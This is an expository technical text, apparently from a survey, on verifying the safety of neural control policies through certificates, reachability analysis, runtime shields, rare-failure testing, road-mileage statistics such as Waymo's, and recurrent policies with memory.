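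If a policy has no certificate, the loop may never end. A state that violates the conditions shows only that the current V is wrong, so the program may keep trying new candidates. To show that the policy is unsafe, the checker needs a failing run.

The network's design can guarantee some conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that never gives two different states the same output. This V is zero only at the target, so they just have to prove that it decreases. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, the policy had 177 parameters and V had 342. The first proof attempt succeeded in all five runs, and the whole process took 4.3 minutes on average. An ordinary network of about the same size needed 5.4 attempts on average, and its guaranteed region was less than a third as large.

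A simple formula for V is still worth trying first. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's other test involved steering a vehicle along a circular path. They extended the proofs beyond the training box, ring by ring, until one failed. An ordinary quadratic formula then guaranteed more than twice the area of the best neural certificate. All these proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in V becomes too small to verify numerically, so they don't establish that the system settles exactly at the target.

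*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the need for a separate proof. Its training penalty bounds the violations over whole sets of states, so a penalty of zero proves all three barrier conditions. Computing these bounds takes only polynomial time, and the method beat earlier ones on most of the paper's test problems, especially those with many variables. Training may still fail to bring the penalty to zero, and then there is no proof.

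Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger extended the loop to random dynamics, using a supermartingale as the certificate. They trained policies to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states with a guaranteed probability, in work that *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports policies with a 95% guarantee on four systems, and certificates for random systems with three to five variables, where a method from 2025 found none.

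Supermartingales are hard to verify with cells because their values can cover a wide range. In the example with the edge, V grows ninefold with each step closer, so the cells near the edge would have to be very small. But the logarithm of V is a straight line. Badings and colleagues therefore use logarithmic certificates, in which the network represents the logarithm of V.

### Does the exponential cost come back?

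The conditions must hold in every state, so the proof still has to cover the whole state space. Marzari and colleagues write that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". *Training with Hard Constraints* also splits the state space into cells, and some runs in its comparison stopped because the computer ran out of memory. The grid argument based on a Lipschitz constant, with a ratio L/m of 20, would need 244 million cells for six variables and 3.4 × 10^18 for twelve.

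With the certificate, however, the checker has to bound only one step, so errors can't build up over hundreds of steps, as they did when Julian and Kochenderfer followed cells through whole encounters. The cells can also be large wherever the condition holds by a wide margin.

Complexity theory suggests that there is no general way to avoid the work, and certificates reduce it only where the boundary is simple. Every safe policy has a barrier certificate, because B can be −1 in the reachable states and 1 everywhere else. But writing down this B may take as much space as listing the states. If every safe policy for a task with yes-or-no variables had a short certificate, then checking safety, which is PSPACE-complete, would be much easier than complexity theorists expect.

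The 2026 neural network verification competition shows roughly what the tools can handle. Ladner and colleagues describe two sets of queries about certificates. One covers control tasks with two to six variables. For each task, a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters combines the policy, the certificate and the system's dynamics. Three tools answered all 12 queries within a limit of about 90 seconds each. The conditions held in six cases and failed in six. The benchmark includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning, so most of the failures may be certificates from before fine-tuning.

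The other set concerns Lyapunov functions for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a task with six variables. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 80 queries, proving 68 and refuting 12, in less than half a minute per query. No other tool proved any. The queries follow the work of Yang and colleagues (2024), who helped to move this field from exact solvers to fast bounds combined with splitting. They worked with general nonlinear equations, but the benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small network that approximates them, so its proofs apply to the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

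The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The same competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but each query about it allows only limited changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel. A certificate query involving 4,000 parameters has to cover every state in the task.

Some systems have a structure that makes it unnecessary to check exponentially many states. The vehicle's next position always rises with its present one, so checking x = 1.2 and x = −1.2 was enough to cover every position in between. A system is **monotone** if raising any state variable never lowers any variable in the next state. Suppose the safe region contains all states whose variables are at most c₁, …, c_d. If the corner state c leads to a state within these limits, then so does every state below it. One calculation therefore covers the whole region, regardless of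 the number of variables.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) extends this idea to barriers with less regular shapes, which it learns from data and verifies with a finite number of checks at the boundary. The policy must preserve monotonicity too. If the vehicle steered back by 1.5 times its distance, its next position would fall as x rises, and the argument would no longer apply.

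### Following a small start region forwards

A checker who doesn't need a guarantee for the whole state space can start with a small box of states and calculate a series of **forward reachable sets**. The set R₀ is the start box, and R_{k+1} contains every state that can follow a state in R_k. If none of the sets up to R_T contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for T steps from anywhere in the box.

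The sets are over-approximations, like the marked cells in the collision avoidance proofs. The tools commonly store each set as a centre and a list of directions in which it extends, and pass this description through the network and the equations of motion. The description doesn't use a grid of cells, so its size doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop tasks. In the hardest successful proof, a drone described by 12 variables must rise to a set altitude and stay there. The drone's network has three layers of 64 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove this property for five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the box of starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a box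 with sides a hundredth as long.

That proof covers a very small part of the state space. Each component of the drone's position and velocity can start anywhere within 0.4 units of zero, but all six angles and rotation rates must start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a drone that starts with a slight tilt. JuliaReach's smaller box also fixes those six variables, and its volume in the other six is only 10^(−12) of the original.

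| Task | State variables | Network | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Ledesma Martin and Pauli) | 2 | 519 parameters in total | Convergence to near the target from part of a box | 4.3 minutes, with training |
| Control tasks (Ladner and colleagues) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Barrier conditions in the whole state space | Up to about 90 seconds |
| Drone in a plane (Ladner and colleagues) | 6 | 275 parameters | Lyapunov conditions between two levels of V | Under 30 seconds |
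| Drone in space (Sasaki and colleagues) | 12 | 3 × 64 neurons | 5 seconds from a small start region | 33 seconds with CORA |

Long runs are difficult because the excess grows with each step. In the competition's pole-balancing task, which has only four variables, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a ten-second run. Only CORA succeeded, and only after shrinking each side of the start box to 40% of its length, which left 2.6% of the volume. No tool solved a four-variable spacecraft docking task, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the task's nonlinear safety rule. The tools solved almost the same set of problems as in 2025. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

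A calculation over a fixed number of steps can sometimes prove safety for all time. If R_k lies inside R₀, every later step can only reach states that the earlier sets already cover. For the vehicle on the track, one step is enough, because a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre is at most 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 metres from it after that step.

Training a network on sets of states can make these proofs much faster. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, CORA took 2.3 seconds with such a network and 412 seconds with a normally trained one. A proof must also use the same update interval as the deployed controller. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds, but a fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a run that violates the requirement.

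### Checking only the states that occur

A **runtime shield** checks each action just before the system carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shield has to deal only with the state the system is in, but someone must first work out which actions are safe there. For a finite task, a program can do this as follows:

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove a state from W if every available action has some chance of leading outside W.
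3. Repeat step 2 until W stops shrinking.
4. In each state that remains, permit only the actions that always lead to a state in W.

On the robot's slippery floor, the program removes (3,3), where a slip leads into the pit. It then removes (2,3) and (1,3), because the robot can slip from (2,3) to (3,3) and from (1,3) to (2,3). The other 21 cells remain in W. At (3,2), the shield blocks the move up and lets the robot go straight, which cuts its risk from 90% to zero.

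The start, (1,3), is not in W, because no policy can rule out three slips in a row. A shield for this state has to accept some risk. For example, it could permit an action if the best possible policy from then on would fail with probability at most 1%. This limits the risk of each decision separately, so the risks can add up over a long run.

A complete shield has to work whatever the network proposes, so it needs a model of all the states that any actions could lead to. For the blood bank, that means the full MDP, which is much larger than the chain under the trained policy. In the 10 × 10 obstacle task, the full MDP was too large for the laptop that checked the trained policy. But the shield remains valid when engineers retrain the network, and its model can leave out variables that don't affect safety. Marzari and colleagues note that shields of this kind have so far worked mainly in small,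 discrete tasks.

With continuous variables, a barrier certificate can replace the table of safe actions. For the vehicle with B(x) = |x| − 1.2 and wind of up to 0.1 metres, the shield permits a steering move u if

|1.2x + u| ≤ 1.1.

At x = 1.1, this requires the vehicle to steer back by at least 0.22 metres. The designer must also prove that a permitted move always exists. The hardest case is x = 1.2, where the vehicle must steer back by at least 0.34 metres. It can steer back by up to 0.5 metres.

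A **fallback controller** takes over when the main network's action could be unsafe. It can be a simple rule with a proven safe region, such as the vehicle's two-neuron policy, even if the main network is too large to verify. The system carries out the network's action only if every state it could lead to lies in the fallback's safe region. Otherwise, the fallback acts. A vehicle that starts in this region stays there whatever the network outputs, because each action either passed this check or came from the fallback, which keeps the vehicle inside.

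It does make assumptions about everything else. If the position sensor can be off by 0.1 metres, the shield must tighten its limit from 1.1 to 0.98, because that error grows to 0.12 metres in the next step. The check also has to finish before the next action is due. If the fallback has no precomputed safe region, the system can calculate forward reachable sets from its current state. In the competition, immrax took 0.12 seconds to cover five seconds of cruise control, where the network acts every 0.1 seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to cover five seconds of drone flight, which would be far too slow, but starting from only the current state and its measurement error should take less time.

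The guarantee covers only safety. If a robot's fallback is to stop, and the network keeps proposing blocked moves, the robot will stand still and never finish its task. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback needs a safe region of its own, and proving that region safe can be as hard as verifying a policy.

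## Searching for rare failures

A policy that is too large for a proof may also fail too rarely for ordinary simulation to measure. A checker can then give up on covering the state space and concentrate the runs where failures are likely. Such a search can show that a failure exists, because anyone can replay the failing run, but it can't show that there are none. Some methods also estimate how often failures happen. The 3/n bound doesn't apply when a targeted search finds nothing, because it assumes runs drawn with the probabilities of real operation.

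### Importance sampling

**Importance sampling** simulates a distorted version of the task in which failures are more common, and corrects for the distortion by giving each run a weight:

weight = (probability of the run in the real task) / (probability of the run in the distorted task).

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failing runs, divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose the robot's slippery floor is longer and the pit lies at (7,3). The policy steers up from (1,3), so the robot falls only if it slips six times in a row, which has a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million ordinary runs.

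If the robot instead slips half the time, one run in 64 ends in the pit, and each of these runs has a weight of (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064. Dividing 0.000064 by 64 gives 10^-6, the correct rate. A standard error of 10% now takes about 6,300 runs, fewer than before by a factor of 16,000. At 3.8 seconds per run, the speed of the *Breakout* simulator, the time falls from 12 years to less than seven hours.

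This method can miss a second kind of failure that the checker didn't think of. Suppose the battery also fails once in a million runs, whether or not the robot slips, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The distorted floor makes slips more common but not battery failures, so there is a 99.4% chance that none of the 6,300 runs includes a battery failure. The estimate would then be about half the true rate. The standard error wouldn't reflect the missing failures, because it is calculated from the same runs.

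If a battery failure does occur, the estimate can be far too high. A run without slips is rarer on the distorted floor than on the real one, so it has a weight of (0.9/0.5)^6, or about 34. A single battery failure in such a run raises the estimate to 0.5%, about 2,700 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to rare outputs of language models, warns that the estimate can fail in this way even when the distortion makes failures more frequent.

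A stronger distortion can be worse because it can make some failures impossible. If the robot always slips, every run ends in the pit with a weight of 10^-6, so one run gives the right probability for the pit. But a failure that requires even one move without a slip can never occur in these runs. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) explains that the distorted task must be able to produce every failure that the real task can.

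The large weights also weaken the guarantees from the section on simulated runs. With weights of up to 34, Hoeffding's formula requires 1,156 (34²) times as many runs as ordinary simulation, unless the checker can prove that no run with a large weight fails. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of runs.

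A program can look for a good distortion itself with the **cross-entropy method**. It simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failing, and changes the probabilities to match how often each event occurred in them. On the long floor, the closest 1% of the first batch are the runs that began with two slips. Slips make up about 40% of the moves in these runs, so the program raises the slip probability from 10% to 40%. At 40%, one run in 244 ends in the pit. The program then repeats the procedure with the new probability.

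This program would learn about slips but never about batteries. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when there are several separate kinds of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) tries to make the search easier by first transforming the space of disturbances with a neural network. Its tests include simulated car racing and an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground.

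### Importance splitting

**Importance splitting** keeps the real probabilities and breaks the rare failure into likelier stages. If each of the events L₁, …, L_m can happen only after the one before it, and L_m is the failure, then

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_m | L_{m−1}).

On the long floor, L_k can stand for "the robot has slipped k times in a row":

1. Simulate the first move 1,000 times. The robot slips in about 100 of these runs.
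2. Save the state after each slip, and start ten new runs from each saved state.
3. Simulate the next move. The robot slips again in about 100 of the 1,000 runs.
4. Repeat until the robot reaches the pit, then multiply the six shares of runs that slipped.

These 6,000 short runs estimate the one-in-a-million rate with a standard error of about 23%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 32,400 short runs, about 3,000 times fewer than ordinary simulation would need. The method dates from the 1950s, and *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) discusses its use for probabilities below 10^-10.

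*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) favors importance splitting over importance sampling for statistical model checking. Finding the perfect distortion for importance sampling typically means going through every transition of the model, which sampling was supposed to avoid. Splitting doesn't require the checker to choose a distortion, but the simulator must be able to save a state and restart from it.

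If only the start state is random, all runs restarted from the same saved state are identical. The program can instead make small random changes to the start states whose runs got furthest toward failure, and keep the new ones whose runs get at least as far. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that this version of splitting works better than the cross-entropy method when there are many variables, and that Norden and colleagues used it in 2019 to estimate the failure probability of driving policies. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling.

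Splitting works only if the stages measure progress toward the failure, and a sudden battery failure has no earlier stages. A misleading measure is worse, because it makes the program drop the runs that were about to fail. In one of Bak and Tran's near-collisions, the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. A program that ranked runs by their distance from that path would probably have dropped this run as safe.

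### Adaptive stress testing

A third approach trains a second policy to make the first one fail. In **adaptive stress testing**, this second policy, called the solver, chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or pedestrian movements. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets this up as an MDP. At each step, the solver picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the policy under test responds. The solver's reward depends on how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure occurred.

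If the reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, the total reward is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The solver therefore looks for the most likely way to fail. On the long floor, a slip has a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.3, and a move without a slip has a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.1. Six slips add up to −13.8, so the bonus for a failure has to be larger than 13.8. Otherwise the solver gets the highest total reward by letting the robot cross safely.

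*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X in simulated encounters between aircraft. The tests found several kinds of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. They also compared the prototype with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, and concluded that ACAS X would be considerably safer. The results became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving. A solver trained with deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it used less computation.

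The search produces a failing run that engineers can study, rather than a failure rate. The probability of that run can be far below the total probability of failure. If a policy can fail through a million different sequences of sensor errors, each with a probability of 10^-12, the total probability of failure is one in a million, which is a million times the probability of any single failing run.

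### Search-based testing and fuzzing

**Fuzzing** is a standard way to find bugs in ordinary software by running it on huge numbers of altered inputs. A program that fuzzes a policy keeps a pool of start states, alters one slightly, runs the policy from the altered state and records any failure. It uses the results to decide which start states to alter next, for example by preferring those from which the policy earned low rewards.

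A failure counts as a fault of the policy only if a better action existed. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running a second policy from the same start, and counts the failure as a fault only if the second policy succeeds. This can miss real faults, because the second policy may fail too. Another possible test is to make the task easier. If a policy crosses a floor with two pits but falls after one is filled in, the failure was avoidable, because its earlier route is still safe.

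Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzing methods with random testing, giving each 12 hours per task and repeating every test five times. The tasks were the mountain car, a two-legged walking robot with 15 start variables, and a car in the driving simulator CARLA, where the methods altered 63 variables. The table shows the average number of distinct failures, with the share of runs in brackets.

| Method | Mountain car | Walking robot | CARLA |
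|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, largely because it spends no time on guidance and so completes more runs. QDFuzz, which looks for failures with different kinds of behaviour, had the highest share of failures on the walking robot but completed less than a third as many runs as random testing. These percentages don't measure how often a policy would fail in real operation, because the methods choose start states without regard to how likely they are.

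The counts also exaggerate the number of separate problems, because two failures count as distinct if they differ at all in how they start or unfold. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by behaviour, the 291 found by MDPFuzz fell into two groups, while the 157 found by random testing fell into about six.

The failures in that study were fairly common. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) chose policies that fail in at most 226 of 100,000 random tests and counted the tests needed to find the first failure. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

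| Task | Failures per 100,000 | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz | Hard cases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 226 | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 | 63 |
| Lunar lander | 164 | 533 | 616 | 567 | 70 |
| Mountain car | 56 | 2,177 | 96 | 656 | 444 |
| Humanoid robot | 112 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 | 525 |

The last column shows Lin and colleagues' own method. It first tests the starting states that a person would expect to be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilted and moving, then places later tests in the largest gaps between earlier ones. It uses no feedback from the policy. Rewards are a poor guide here because a well-trained policy gets nearly the same reward in every successful run. In pole balancing, every successful run earns exactly 500.

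Small differences in this table could easily be due to chance, since an average over 20 repetitions has a standard error of about 22% for random testing. MDPFuzz's result on the mountain car also excludes the 2,000 successful runs it was given for preparation. Including them raises its total to about 2,100, almost the same as random testing.

The hard-cases method depends on a good guess about what is difficult. Eniser and colleagues showed that a policy can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. Lin and colleagues cite this result as the reason their method also spreads its tests out.

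Retraining a policy on its known failures doesn't necessarily make it safer. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the failures QDFuzz found. Afterward, QDFuzz found 42% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. On a fixed set of 1,000 random starts, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, and 1.5% of the starts were new failures. These figures imply that retraining fixed about 12 of the 16 original failures and introduced about 15 others. A checker should therefore test a repaired policy with a different search method and with random runs.

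The methods also had almost no failing start states in common, which suggests that each missed most of the failures. If two independent searches find 100 failures each and only one is found by both, the best estimate of the total is 100 × 100 / 1 = 10,000. The real searches favour different parts of the state space, so this calculation would overstate the total. Even so, many failures may remain after one search stops finding new ones.

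### Do coverage measures predict faults?

Testers often report a coverage percentage to show how thorough they were. The simplest measure divides the state space into cells and gives the percentage that the runs visited. This percentage depends on what counts as a cell. The 5,209 states of the blood bank's chain are only 0.00004% of all combinations of variable values, but they are all the states that matter for the stockout risk from the given start. In a continuous task, a run through a cell shows only what the policy did at the points the run passed through.

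Another measure is **pairwise coverage**, which requires that, for any two variables, every pair of values appears in at least one test. Twelve variables with ten values each have 6,600 pairs. One test covers 66 of them, and about 120 well-chosen tests can cover them all, whereas testing every combination would take 10^12 tests. Full pairwise coverage finds every failure that depends on only two values, but it can miss failures that need three or more, such as the fall of the robot on the long floor, which happens only after a combination of six slips.

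**Neuron coverage** is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test switches on. The three neurons in the section on grids produce a spike between 0.54 and 0.56. A single test at x = 0.6 switches on all three, so neuron coverage is 100%, but the test misses the spike. Adding a test at x = 0.5, where all three are off, doesn't help. The spike appears where some neurons are on and others are off, and the number of such combinations can grow exponentially.

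Evidence from policy testing also suggests that state coverage is a poor guide for finding failures. MDPFuzz originally used state coverage to guide its search, but a later replication found that simpler versions without it often discovered more failures in less time. Kang and colleagues used the updated version. SeqDivFuzz, which relies mainly on state coverage, found the fewest failures on two of the three tasks.

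Part of the reason is that calculating coverage takes time, but SeqDivFuzz also had a lower share of failing runs than random testing on both tasks. SeqDivFuzz also cuts short any run that resembles earlier ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Its failures were the only set that, when used for retraining, reduced the number of failures found by each of the six methods, by between 2% and 80%. Coverage may therefore help a tester collect varied examples, but the tester can infer little from a high percentage about how many faults remain.

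### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Road testing uses the real world in place of a simulator, so the checker can't make rare events more common. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, with miles in place of runs, self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates a similar rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which gives 272 million miles.

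The required distance is much longer if the cars have some fatal crashes, or if the aim is to measure the rate of fatal crashes. It is much shorter for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Fatalities | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
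| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than any distance in the injury column but less than any in the fatality column.

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures imply about three, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Chance could not explain gaps this large, but errors in the human benchmark could change their size. For example, drivers don't report many of their crashes, so Waymo had to adjust the human injury rate upward.

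An independent study of about 50 million of these miles reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The researchers had to judge from crash descriptions which ones a person would have reported. They could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

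The record can't yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The 275 million miles would have to be free of fatal crashes, but Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a pileup in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding SUV hit a line of vehicles that included a stopped Waymo. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo and then being hit by another car.

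Waymo was apparently not at fault in either crash, but excluding such crashes would be fair only if the human benchmark excluded them too. If both crashes count, the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. A car whose true fatality rate is 80% below the human rate would have an 87% chance of at most two fatalities over that distance. The 11 billion miles in the table are necessary only if the improvement is as small as 20%.

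The human benchmark would also need adjusting, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. The national rate also counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts the vehicles involved in each type of crash.

A low average crash rate doesn't rule out a specific fault. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because the vehicles could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Suppose a car meets such a flood once in ten million miles and has an injury crash every time. That would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, which would be hard to notice beside a human rate of 3.77.

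The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. A retrained policy may behave differently in any state, so the combined record is not a test of the latest version. Even at five million miles a week, a single version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably replace it before then. The company therefore uses other evidence, including simulations, to decide whether to release a version. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This test focuses on situations known to be deadly, but it includes only those where humans have already failed.

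How much the miles add depends on the strength of this other evidence. A researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. Suppose a new version has a fatality rate of either 0.1 or 2 per 100 million miles, and it drives 100 million miles without a fatality. An engineer who had been 90% sure of the lower rate should now be 98% sure. One who had been only 10% sure should now be 43% sure, and should still think the higher rate more likely.

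## Policies with memory and language models

Enumeration visits each state once, stores the policy's action for that state, and uses that action in every run that reaches it. This is correct only if the action depends on nothing but the current state. A policy with memory can choose different actions in the same state, depending on how the run got there.

Suppose the robot on the slippery floor remembers its last move. It steers up on its first two moves. On the third, it steers down if it has just slipped, and otherwise steers up, or goes straight if it is already in the top row. The robot reaches (3,4) if it slips on exactly one of its first two moves. If it slipped on the first, it steers up and is safe. If it slipped on the second, it steers down and falls into the pit with probability 90%. The total risk of falling is 8.2%, which includes 0.1% from slipping three times in a row. A program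 that queries the policy only once at (3,4) stores the first action it gets, so it reports a risk of either 0.1% or 16.3%.

### Pairs of state and memory

To get the right answer, the program has to enumerate pairs (s, n), where s is the state and n is the content of the memory. If z is what the policy observes in s, the probability of moving from one pair to the next is

P((s, n), (s', n')) = η(n' | n, z) × Σ π(a | n, z) × P(s' | s, a), summed over all actions a,

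where η is the rule that updates the memory. S states and N possible memories give at most S × N pairs. The robot has to remember only one yes-or-no fact, so its 25 cells become at most 50 pairs.

Engineers often add memory because the policy can't observe the whole state, which makes the task a **partially observable MDP** (POMDP). *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives an example with five states, three of which look the same to the policy. A run starts in one of these three at random, and the policy should reach the goal with a probability of at least 90%. A policy that always goes up succeeds one time in three. A policy that alternates between up and down meets the requirement with only two memory states.

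A **recurrent neural network** has a far larger memory. At each step it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden vector, from the previous hidden vector and the latest observation. A vector of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^2048, or about 10^616, possible values. Even if each number could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 3 × 10^30 possible vectors.

Most of these values never occur, but the number that do can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a policy has no memory, two runs merge as soon as they reach the same state. With a recurrent policy, their hidden vectors usually still differ in some decimal place, so the checker has to follow both runs. If each step has two possible random outcomes, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and 10^60 after 200. The checker can therefore enumerate short runs of a recurrent policy, but not runs as long as the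 blood bank's.

Another option is to ignore the policy and compute the worst result that any choice of actions can produce in the full MDP. This bound also covers policies with memory, because some memoryless policy is at least as likely ever to reach a bad state as any policy with memory. In the sepsis model, for example, every policy, with or without memory, has a survival rate of at least 63.3%. But the bound is usually too loose to distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

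### Extracting a finite-state machine

Carr and colleagues replace the recurrent network with a machine that has only a few memories:

1. Simulate runs of a policy that can see the whole state, and train a recurrent network to copy its actions from the observations alone.
2. Insert a bottleneck that compresses the hidden vector to B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^B memories.
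3. Simulate more runs and record which memory follows each combination of memory, action and observation. The resulting table is a **finite-state controller**.
4. Build the Markov chain of state and memory pairs, and check it with PRISM or Storm.
5. If the check fails, look at the controller's choices in the critical states. If they are close to random, train the network on more runs from those states. Otherwise, allow more memories.

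The controllers can be small. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extracted controllers with 2 to 16 memories for 13 tasks. In the 2021 study, performance hardly improved beyond six to eight memories.

The number of pairs grows as expected. For a robot that avoids a moving obstacle on a 4 × 4 grid, the chain had 13,373 states with a hand-designed controller with two memories and 53,477 with eight, almost four times as many. The success rate was 92% in both cases. On a 30 × 30 grid, the full procedure took 17 hours and produced a chain of four million states. On a 40 × 40 grid, it exceeded the 28-hour time limit.

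Carr and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the controller, not to the network. Rounding discards information, and the table contains only what happened in simulated runs, so the network may act differently from the controller in a state where the controller is safe. The proof is useful only if the controller itself is deployed.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid the 3^B growth by training a second network whose memory can take only a chosen number of values. With three memory values, this worked on models of up to 520,000 states, or at most 1.56 million pairs of state and memory value. In the largest task, a drone problem, the original network succeeded in 61% of simulated runs. The extracted controllers had an exact success probability of 58%, compared with 40% for a leading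 solver that does not use neural networks.

The loss was larger when one policy had to handle many versions of a task. In an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 versions, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the second network keep a continuous memory, it matched the original, so the gap came from the limit on the number of memories. A policy that relies heavily on its memory is therefore likely to be hard to replace with a small controller.

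### Estimating the share of bad memories

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original network and settle for an estimate. They fix a state and estimate the share of its possible memories that make the policy pick a forbidden action. This is a single-decision check. Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

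1. During training, record which hidden vectors occur in which states.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a given hidden vector can occur in a given state.
3. Draw hidden vectors at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on the accepted vectors and report the share that leads to the forbidden action.

The table shows the results for robots that must avoid obstacles on a grid. The margins are for 99% confidence.

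| Grid | Numbers in hidden vector | Conventional verifier | RNN-ProVe | Random vectors, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44%, 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0, 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01%, 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05, 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61, 0.02 s | 4.94% |

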